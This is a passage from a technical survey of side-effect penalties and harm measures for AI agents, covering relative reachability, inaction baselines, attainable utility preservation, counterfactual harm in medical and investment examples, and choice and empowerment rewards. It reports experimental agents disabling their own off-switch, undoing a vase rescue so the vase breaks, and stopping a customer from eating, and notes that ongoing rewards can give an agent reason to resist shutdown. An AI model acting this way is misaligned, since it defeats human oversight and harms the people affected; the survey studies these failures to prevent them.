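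In the restaurant, the agent loses access to every state that contains the dish once the customer has eaten it. This counts as a loss relative to the initial state, and the agent can avoid it by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 (the customer goes hungry) to 1. Agents with relative reachability and the initial-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Scores were close to 1 with either inaction baseline, because the customer would have eaten the dish even if the agent had done nothing.

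A term based on other people's values can have the same problem. If two customers want the dish, the value for one falls when the other eats it. An agent rewarded for keeping the second customer's value at its initial level has a reason to stop the first from eating the dish.

### Offsetting

The baseline of inaction throughout has a different flaw. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With this baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and then put it back on the belt to break.

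Offsetting occurs when an agent undoes its own effects to get closer to the baseline. If an agent takes a vase off a belt where it would have broken, the intact vase is a departure from the baseline of doing nothing, and the agent receives a small penalty for it at every step. One-step inaction removes the problem because, once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, and the agent has nothing to undo.

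The fish example shows when this matters for terms about other people. Suppose the acting agent's task is to put the fish in the fridge, which keeps the cook's value at 10 instead of 4. A harm-only term is zero because the cook loses nothing, so the agent has no reason to take the fish out again. A term that penalizes changes in both directions subtracts six points per step until the fish is back on the counter.

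But ignoring gains doesn't always prevent offsetting. Relative reachability ignores gains in the reachability of each state, yet the agent still put the vase back. It did so because an intact vase makes the states with a broken vase slightly slower to reach. A harm-only term that covers many people has a similar weakness if any of them would have been better off without the agent's help.

Some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With inaction throughout as the baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. It has no such reason under one-step inaction, because the open door becomes part of the default as soon as the agent has opened it.

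Researchers usually combine one-step inaction with a simulation of what would happen later if the agent did nothing more. This catches some delayed harm, such as a vase dropped from a tall building, which is still intact one step later. It doesn't solve the door case, because the agent receives a penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty.

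*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives an example in which the same flaw could kill someone. A car speeds up and then travels at a constant speed unless the agent does something, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and the agent may even be penalized for braking.

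Krakovna earlier favoured one-step inaction but changed her recommendation because of cases like these. She now suggests inaction throughout, with a task reward that the agent receives at every step in which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. A reward that continues after the task is done also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. If that reward is large enough to prevent offsetting, the agent may pursue it despite the side effects.

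How long ago the agent caused a change also matters. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) accept short-term offsetting, such as closing a door, but warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people have since made decisions based on them. If a robot moved everyone's tools a year ago, moving them back now would disrupt their work again.

### Future tasks that would have been possible anyway

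The 2020 method rewards the acting agent for how well it could carry out possible future tasks. This is the method behind the comparison agent in the kitchen that considered only its own abilities. In its basic form, the added reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

where *F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the agent's best possible value on that task starting from *s*, and β sets the weight. The factor *D*(*s*) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ elsewhere. Each future task is to reach a particular state.

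This version encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a two-state world in which "dish present" changes permanently to "dish eaten" by default. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a reason to stop the change unless "dish eaten" is at least a hundred times as likely to be a future goal as "dish present".

They therefore add a baseline policy and run it from the start alongside the agent. In a world without chance, this replaces *V*ᵢ(*s*) with

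$$\min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(b)\big)$$

where *b* is the state the baseline policy would have reached by then. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if it would have become impossible by default.

They also formally define interference. With the task reward set to zero, the agent should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy, so there is an interference incentive if some other policy earns more. The new term passes this test because the minimum can't exceed *V*ᵢ(*b*) whatever the agent does, and an agent that follows the baseline policy gets exactly *V*ᵢ(*b*) at every step.

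The argument also holds if *V*ᵢ is another agent's value function. If the agent receives a term at every step that counts only harm relative to a reference policy, that term gives it no reason to meddle when it has no task.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode for agents that computed the added reward exactly. In the last column, the agent collects coins in a room with two boxes that can get stuck.

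| Added reward | Dish taken from customer | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the starting state fails in the last two columns because the task makes a return impossible. The coins, for example, disappear when the agent collects them. The agent then loses that reward however it treats the boxes, so the reward gives it no incentive to be careful with them.

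Exact computation ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network approximation could handle them but was less reliable. The agent using it still took the customer's dish 0.05 times per episode with the baseline, compared with 0.64 without the baseline, and left about one of the three boxes stuck.

The guarantee fails when events depend on chance. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person when this happens, or break the vase itself when it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the right comparison is with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the occasion to find out, but a robot in a real room can't.

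### Protecting others through the agent's own abilities

Attainable utility preservation uses a similar idea with a wider range of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

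Here *R* is the task reward, *Q*ᵢ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward *i* after an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The baseline is inaction for one step. The denominator keeps the penalty on a stable scale.

The penalty covers increases as well as decreases to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. That is an increase compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't apply. A term that penalizes only harm to other people lacks this protection, unless those people's value functions include being able to switch the agent off.

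Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small worlds, changing one design choice at a time. The full version, which also simulates several steps of inaction, passed every test. With the initial-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person and disabled its own off-switch. With a baseline of inaction from the start, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. When the method counted only decreases, the agent disabled its off-switch.

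A version that compared acting with doing nothing for only a single step also led the agent to disable the switch. The agent had two steps in which to disable it, so doing nothing on the first left the option open for the second. Under an auxiliary reward of one point per step for staying on, disabling the switch at once therefore changed the discounted reward the agent could collect by only 1 point. Measured against being shut down, the change would have been 250 points at a discount factor of 0.996.

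The method needs little information about what matters. Five random reward functions were enough in one of the small worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used just one random reward function in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and the agent still avoided many side effects. They argue that damage tends to affect many goals at once, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue a random goal also tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

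However, all of these are the agent's own abilities. Other people benefit only if they can do the same things as the agent and need the same things from the world. In the earlier peanut kitchen example, abilities differed, and the robot had no reason to disinfect anything because it had no allergy.

Agents with the same abilities can still have different needs. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simulated six agents who all wanted to play with the same doll, but each entered and left by a different door. When the acting agent considered only its own future tasks, it left the doll beside its own door. With the harm-only reward, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving the doll would have made things worse for one of the others.

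Distance causes the same problem. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner notes that a broken vase on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's own values. If the agent will never go there, it loses nothing, even if the vase mattered to its owner.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) may offer a way around this. It extends the penalty from the agent's own returns to arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts λ while the system runs to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The scores could in principle be estimates of how other people are faring, but someone would still have to supply those estimates.

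### Doing nothing in a job with duties

Simulated worlds usually have an explicit action for doing nothing. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna pointed out that doing nothing is not so clearly defined in the real world. For example, a robot that stops moving in a doorway blocks the door.

The problem is worse for an agent that is already performing a task. If a self-driving car's software does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent with one-step inaction as its baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash. Lindner and colleagues observe that using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't help if the software took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

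Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that it should be what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Their view is reasonable for a bystander but much less so for an agent whose job is to prevent that outcome.

It also matters whether "doing nothing" means standing idle or never having been there. Suppose a household buys a robot to put food away, and its members stop doing it themselves. If the robot stands idle, the fish spoils and the cook's value falls to 4. If they had never bought the robot, somebody would have put the fish in the fridge, and the value would have stayed at 10. A robot that lets the fish spoil has caused no loss compared with standing idle, but a loss of 6 compared with never having been there.

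Comparing the real world with one in which the agent was never present becomes less useful over time. Krakovna said in the interview that if an agent runs continuously, the imagined world without it keeps drifting further from the real one. After a robot has been in a household for ten years, nobody can say what the household would have been like without it.

That leaves a reference policy that includes the duties of the job, such as following the road or putting food away. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design one, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. If the designer trains this policy on ordinary human driving, it will include ordinary speeding, and the reward won't penalize the car for the risk that speeding adds.

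## Losses on average and losses the agent causes

After choosing a baseline, a designer must still decide how to compare it with the real world when outcomes depend on chance. A value is an expected return, so a penalty on falls in value compares averages. If an action raises the average, the penalty is zero, even if the action leaves some people worse off than they would have been.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

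In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

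To calculate who would have lived, they give patients three hidden traits that occur independently. Half the patients are robust enough to recover on their own, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic. For 100 patients, this gives:

| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
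|---|---|---|---|
| Would have died | Lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived | Dies | 0 | 10 |

The last row gives the harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the average harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

A penalty on the fall in expected value misses this. Write *U*(*a*) for a patient's utility after treatment *a*, and *U*(ā) for what the same patient would have had without treatment. The two ways of measuring the loss are

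$$\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[U(\bar a)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a)]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\big)\big]$$

The first is max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 for both treatments, because the patients saved outnumber the patients killed. The second is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

Measuring each patient's loss after the outcome is known doesn't solve the problem. The harm-only reward in the kitchen example compared the value of the final state with the value at the start. An untreated patient starts with a value of 0.5, so each death counts as a loss of 0.5. Twenty patients in a hundred die under either treatment, so the average loss is 0.1 for both. The reward now penalizes Treatment 1 for deaths that the disease caused.

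### Harm, benefit and the exchange rate

The second measure is based on the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Richens and colleagues call the most widely accepted definition. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not taken it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a specific default action ā, which could be a placebo or the standard clinical routine.

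The calculation needs a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that determine each outcome from the action, the circumstances and some noise variables, which stand for everything else that matters, such as a patient's hidden traits. To find out what would have happened, one infers the likely noise from what did happen, keeps it fixed, changes the action and solves the equations again. The harm of action *a* in circumstances *x*, given outcome *y*, is

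$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\big\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big\}$$

where *y*\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced for the same person. The benefit *b* has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If a patient dies after treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because half of allergic patients are robust and would have recovered. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm before treatment is 0.1.

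Their first theorem connects these quantities to expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x]$$

Each patient's change in utility is either a benefit or a harm, so the average change equals the average benefit minus the average harm. Treatment 1 has an average benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has an average benefit of 0.4 and an average harm of 0.1. Both raise expected utility by 0.3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer one over the other.

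Richens and colleagues therefore replace the utility with a harm-penalized utility:

$$U(a,x,y) - \lambda\, h(a,x,y)$$

By the theorem, maximizing its average is the same as maximizing expected benefit minus (1 + λ) times expected harm. The agent accepts one unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With any positive λ, it chooses treatment 1 over treatment 2. If treatment 1 is unavailable, it still prefers treatment 2 to no treatment when λ is below 3, because treatment 2's benefit is four times its harm.

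### An assistant with Alice's money

Penalizing harm can lead to very different behaviour from penalizing risk. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100, so it has roughly a one in six chance of being negative. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number *K* from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

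An assistant that maximizes the expected return chooses *K* = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximizes the expected return minus λ times its variance. It scores the clever trade at 110 − 10,000λ and cancellation at 80. For multiplying the investment, the best *K* is 1/(200λ), which gives a score of 1/(4λ), unless that *K* exceeds the limit of 20. The assistant multiplies the investment if λ is below 0.003125 and cancels it if λ is higher. It never makes the trade, though the trade would leave Alice $10 better off in every case. The market's fluctuations count against the trade, although Alice would have faced them anyway.

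A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment. Cancelling would harm Alice by about $51 on average, because she would miss any return above $80. The trade does no harm and scores 110 for every λ.

However, this assistant isn't necessarily cautious. Multiplying the investment by *K* causes an average harm of only $8.33 × (*K* − 1), because it makes Alice worse off only when the return is negative. If λ is below about 11.9, the assistant still chooses *K* = 20. At λ = 10, for example, it requires $11 of benefit per dollar of harm, and multiplying the investment provides about $13. The example treats every dollar as equally important to Alice. If losing $2,000 would ruin her, her utility function has to reflect that, because a moderate harm penalty won't protect her.

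### What rewards based on outcomes can't distinguish

A designer might try to get the same behaviour from an ordinary reward, for instance by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call such an objective factual, meaning that it is the average of some score *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*) that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Discounted rewards and learned models of human feedback are both factual.

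They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if maximizing it can lead to such an action. They prove three theorems about single decisions, assuming that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

Maximizing the harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful if λ is positive (Theorem 2). This follows almost directly from the definition, because an action with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher.

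The other two theorems assume that the user cares about outcomes as well as actions, in the sense that the best outcome of each action under consideration is better than the worst outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated violates this assumption. If the assumption holds for the default action and one other, the probabilities of the outcomes can change so that maximizing the user's own expected utility becomes strictly harmful (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective if the assumption holds for the default action and two others. Retraining the agent on the same objective after the change doesn't help.

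For example, if only patients who would have died anyway are allergic to treatment 2, its harm is 0. If only patients who would have recovered untreated are allergic, its harm is 0.2. In both worlds, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover, so a factual objective gives treatment 2 the same score. If another treatment also has an 80% recovery rate but a harm of 0.1, the right choice between the two treatments depends on the world, but the objective ranks them the same way in both.

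These theorems prove that a bad environment exists, not that an agent is likely to encounter one or would do much harm there. Theorem 3 also depends on an exact tie. An agent that maximizes the user's expected utility always picks an action with the highest expected utility, so its choice can be strictly harmful only if a less harmful action has the same expected utility. Breaking ties in favor of the less harmful action would avoid this.

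The proof of Theorem 4 also relies on ties and doesn't allow the agent to take the default action. A reward for always taking the default is factual, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default does no harm compared with itself. If the default were no treatment, a doctor with that reward would never treat anyone. For agents that have to choose among other actions, the theorem does show that no fixed way of scoring outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment. A factual reward can still work well while the environment stays the same.

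### Lower drug doses

Richens and colleagues also applied the harm penalty to a model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective patients. The model's parameters came from a meta-analysis of clinical trials, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a harm penalty with λ = 100 reduced it to 17.3 mg. Lower doses could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average effect, or by 50% while giving up 0.2%.

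In absolute terms, the harm avoided is small. With the published parameters, the most effective dose improves symptoms by an average of about 10.4 points, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. About four patients in a thousand would do worse with the drug than without it. Giving up 2% of the effect therefore means losing about 0.2 points per patient to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only if the designer puts a very high weight on harm.

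The harm estimate also depends on the assumption that part of the variation in each patient's symptoms is noise that would have been the same at any dose, and so cancels out when comparing doses. A trial can't check this directly, because nobody can observe the same patient at two doses at once.

### A rival definition

The philosopher Ben Bradley has called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and argued for replacing the concept. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to keep the concept by defining it differently. Their definition uses a default utility *d*, a level of wellbeing below which harm becomes possible, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if that person ends up below *d* and taking that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

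"Caused" has a technical meaning here. One can test whether an action caused an outcome by changing the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. Richens and colleagues' basic formula uses the simpler "but-for" test, which changes the action and lets everything else follow from it.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure the amount of harm as

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

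where *u*(*o*) is the utility of the actual outcome and *u*(*o′*) is the utility of the better outcome. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

This changes the results for the two treatments. With the utility of a cured patient as the default, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients before the disease can, so it causes all of those deaths. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% to die, but only 80% of them, or 16% of all patients, would have survived with treatment 2.

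Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone harms nobody. Minimizing harm would then favour no treatment over treatment 2. This is a problem for an agent that only minimizes harm, but the harm-penalized utility still favours treatment 2 unless λ is above 3.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison and needn't be a good action. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the default can be treatment 1, and a doctor who withholds it causes an expected harm of 0.3. They also reject the figure of 16%. Treatment 1 may be less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, but medical trials usually measure harm against a control group, not against the best possible treatment for each patient.

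Choosing a default utility can be just as difficult. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures them completely or kills them. Say the risk of death is 10%. If the default is perfect health, the harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has got used to life on medication, the harm is 0 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since people who disagree about whether an action is harmful often disagree about the default.

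### Thieves, gifts and a drowning soldier

Pre-emption is a difficult case for any definition of harm based on what would have happened otherwise. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so under the but-for test the drone did no harm. The definition Beckers and colleagues propose lets us hold fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill anyone, and the drone then counts as the cause of the deaths.

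Richens and colleagues handle such cases with path-specific harm, which excludes selected effects of an action. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, the calculation excludes the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. On this calculation, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had not stolen them, so Alice has harmed him.

But someone has to decide which effects to ignore. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two stories have the same causal model. Alice harms Bob in both if only her direct effect on him counts, and in neither if her effect on Eve counts too. Richens and colleagues think the direct effect matters in the robbery and the overall effect in the shooting. In response to the complaint that they give no rule for choosing, they compare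 harm to the effect of a drug, which also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure.

A definition also has to separate harming someone from failing to help them. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she hasn't harmed him. If the default action is to give him nothing, the harm is zero. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

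The default utility works for the simple gift, but Richens and colleagues construct a version where it fails. Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club, and Alice doesn't know this. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. With the default that high, Alice also harms Bob under the rival definition, because she could have prevented the robbery by giving him a club.

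They make a similar argument about an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The rival definition lets us imagine a rescue attempt in which the first sharpshooter still doesn't fire. The soldier survives in that imagined case, so the officer's inaction counts as harm even though no real choice could have saved the soldier.

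The rival definition is also harder to compute. In the worst case, computation time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, because the calculation must search both alternative actions and sets of facts to keep fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect this to be manageable in practice, since many cases involve few variables. Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug-dose model has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, which the search can't list one by one.

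### Longer tasks and more people

These examples involve a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, Richens and colleagues propose adding the harm penalty to the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of an action in terms of the next reward and what follows:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') - \lambda\, h(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_\lambda(s',a')\Big]$$

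*R* is the patient's reward, π is the agent's policy, and *h* compares the patient's reward at this step with the reward the default treatment would have given. They suggest using it to learn treatment plans, with standard clinical practice as the default, but report no experiments.

Like the one-step inaction baseline, this version can miss delayed harm. If a drug has no noticeable effect today but damages the patient's liver next month, the default next month also starts from a damaged liver, so the agent never receives a harm penalty. The damage still lowers the reward, but without the extra weight λ. Comparing whole future returns would catch the damage, but the causal model would have to predict months of life under a treatment the patient never received.

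The equation also assumes that the agent's reward is the patient's reward. An agent with its own task would need a separate harm term for each person it affects, and a way to combine them. Beckers and colleagues warn against simply adding these terms. A policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems much worse if the victims all belong to one poor community than if they are a random sample of the population. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to a designated group exceeds the population's average by a set amount.

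Adding up the harm may not protect individuals either. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. If the default is to leave Billy alone, killing him brings a benefit of five lives and a harm of one. An agent that maximizes the total harm-penalized utility would kill him for any λ below 4.

When people react to one another, the designer also has to decide whether the agent is responsible for harm that results from someone else's reaction. Richens and colleagues suggest using a high λ for direct harm and a lower one for harm through other agents.

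### When nobody knows the causal model

Outside a simulator, the causal model is usually unknown. The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2, for example, depends on the assumption that allergic patients are as likely to be robust as anyone else.

Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm if the model is unknown. When patients either survive or die, the harm can't exceed the share who would survive untreated or the share who die after treatment, whichever is smaller. The bound is 0.2 for both treatments. An agent that uses it never underestimates the expected harm, but can no longer tell the treatments apart. If λ is above 1.5, the agent uses neither, although treatment 1 harms nobody.

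The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether an AI expects its own actions to cause harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who can see an AI's decisions and their results but not its internal model of the world. They assume that the AI maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts how often each decision leads to each outcome, and they prove that the observer can only narrow the harm the AI expects to a range.

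The formula printed in their theorem bounds the probability that both the decision and the default turn out well, which is a different quantity from the harm they define. Applying the same reasoning to their definition gives

$$\max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid d_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid d]\} \;\le\; \text{expected harm} \;\le\; \min\{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid d_0],\; 1 - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid d]\}$$

where *Y* is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, *d* is the AI's decision and *d*₀ is the default. The lower bound is the fall in the average, which is zero for both treatments, and the upper bound is 0.2. If a medical AI prescribes treatment 2, it may expect to kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, or it may expect every death to be of that kind. Its prescriptions and the recovery rates are consistent with both. If its predictions are only approximately correct, the range is wider still.

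## Choice and empowerment as stand-ins for unknown goals

Each of the harm measures so far requires some account of what is good for the other person, such as a value function or a utility for every outcome. A robot that meets a stranger in a corridor has neither, but it can still hold the door open, because the stranger may well want to go through.

Franzmeyer and colleagues reward an agent for the number or variety of states another agent can reach. They define three versions of this reward and call all of them "choice".

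### Three measures of choice

Suppose the other agent is in state *s* at time *t* and follows a policy π. Its state *n* steps later is a random variable *S* with the subscript *t* + *n*, and *n* is called the horizon. Discrete choice is the number of states this could turn out to be:

$$DC^n(s_t) = \big|\{s : P(S_{t+n}=s \mid s_t, \pi) > 0\}\big|$$

Entropic choice also takes the probabilities into account:

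$$EC^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t) = -\sum_s P(S_{t+n}=s \mid s_t,\pi)\,\log_2 P(S_{t+n}=s \mid s_t,\pi)$$

*H* is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ *k*, if all *k* possible outcomes are equally likely. Entropic choice therefore never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice.

Immediate choice is the entropy of the other agent's next action:

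$$IC(s_t) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads with certainty to a different state. It takes much less computation because it requires only the other agent's policy.

Suppose a person can reach five cells of a grid, and a robot opens a door to four more. Discrete choice rises from 5 to 9. If the person is equally likely to end up in any reachable cell, entropic choice rises from log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If they go through the door only one time in ten, it rises to 2.76 bits.

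All three measures depend on what the person tends to do. Someone who is certain to walk to one cell has an entropic choice of 0 bits, however many doors are open. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the other agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it favours better actions but takes every action with some probability. Under this assumption, discrete choice counts every state the agent could reach.

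### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its later states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use it as a reward for assistants and write it as

$$\mathcal{E}^n(s_t) = \max_{p(A^n)} \big[H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, s_t)\big]$$

Here *A*ⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions fixed in advance, and *p* is any probability distribution over such sequences. The first entropy measures how varied the final states are. The second measures the variety that remains once the actions are known, which is due to chance. The difference is the mutual information between actions and final states. The distribution *p* is used only for the calculation, and no agent has to choose its actions according to it.

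Franzmeyer and colleagues show when empowerment coincides with entropic choice. In a deterministic environment, if one replaces the maximizing *p* with the other agent's actual policy, the second entropy is zero and only entropic choice is left. If one keeps the maximum, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, which equals the logarithm of discrete choice for a Boltzmann-rational agent. With the door open and all nine cells equally likely, all of these measures give 3.17 bits. For the person who rarely uses the door, empowerment is still 3.17 bits, but entropic choice is 2.76 bits.

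Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), drop the maximum and use the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. They call the result effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

*I* is mutual information, *a*ᴴ is the person's action, and *s*⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. Over a single step, this information equals entropic choice if the person's action fully determines the next state. It equals empowerment if the person also chooses actions in the way that maximizes it. Over longer periods the measures differ, because effective empowerment relates later states to one action at a time and adds up the results.

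Effective empowerment is easier to estimate than ordinary empowerment because the assistant can learn it from observed behaviour. To estimate ordinary empowerment, the assistant must know every action available to the person and, in practice, have a simulator to try them in.

The idea also applies outside grid environments. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that learns to write the parts of a program that a language model can easily predict, then stop and leave the less predictable design decisions to the programmer.

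### Leaving out the acting agent's own variety

When two agents share a world, the state includes both their positions. An acting agent that maximizes the entropy of the whole state can therefore raise its reward by moving at random.

Suppose a door stays open only while the robot stands on a switch. If the robot stays there, the person can reach nine cells and the robot occupies one, so the entropy of their joint position is 3.17 bits. If the robot wanders at random among four cells, the door shuts and the person can reach only five. That gives 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of positions, or 4.32 bits. The robot gets more reward by wandering, even though this locks the person in.

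Franzmeyer and colleagues correct for this by measuring the entropy that remains once the acting agent's own actions are known:

$$EC^n(s_t) = H\big(S_{t+n} \mid A_{\text{acting}}^{t:t+n-1}, \pi, s_t\big)$$

This equals the joint entropy of the final state and the acting agent's actions, minus the entropy of those actions. In the example, the robot now earns only the person's 2.32 bits by wandering, so it does better by standing on the switch. Franzmeyer and colleagues simplify the calculation in their grid experiments by assuming that the acting agent will stay where it is for the next *n* steps. Immediate choice needs no correction when both agents move at once, because it involves only the other agent's next action.

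### Why more options should help

The case for these rewards begins with needs that agents with very different goals often share, such as resources and staying alive. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the ability to reach many future states is one of the most general of these needs. This ability depends on staying alive and having whatever resources later actions require. They argue that when a robot doesn't know a person's goal, its best chance of helping is to increase that person's ability to reach many future states.

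They support this with a theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, about an agent at a fork. The left passage leads to one room, and the right passage, which is equally long, leads to a choice of two. The agent can't leave a room after entering it. If one of the three rooms contains a prize, going right is optimal for two of the three possible locations.

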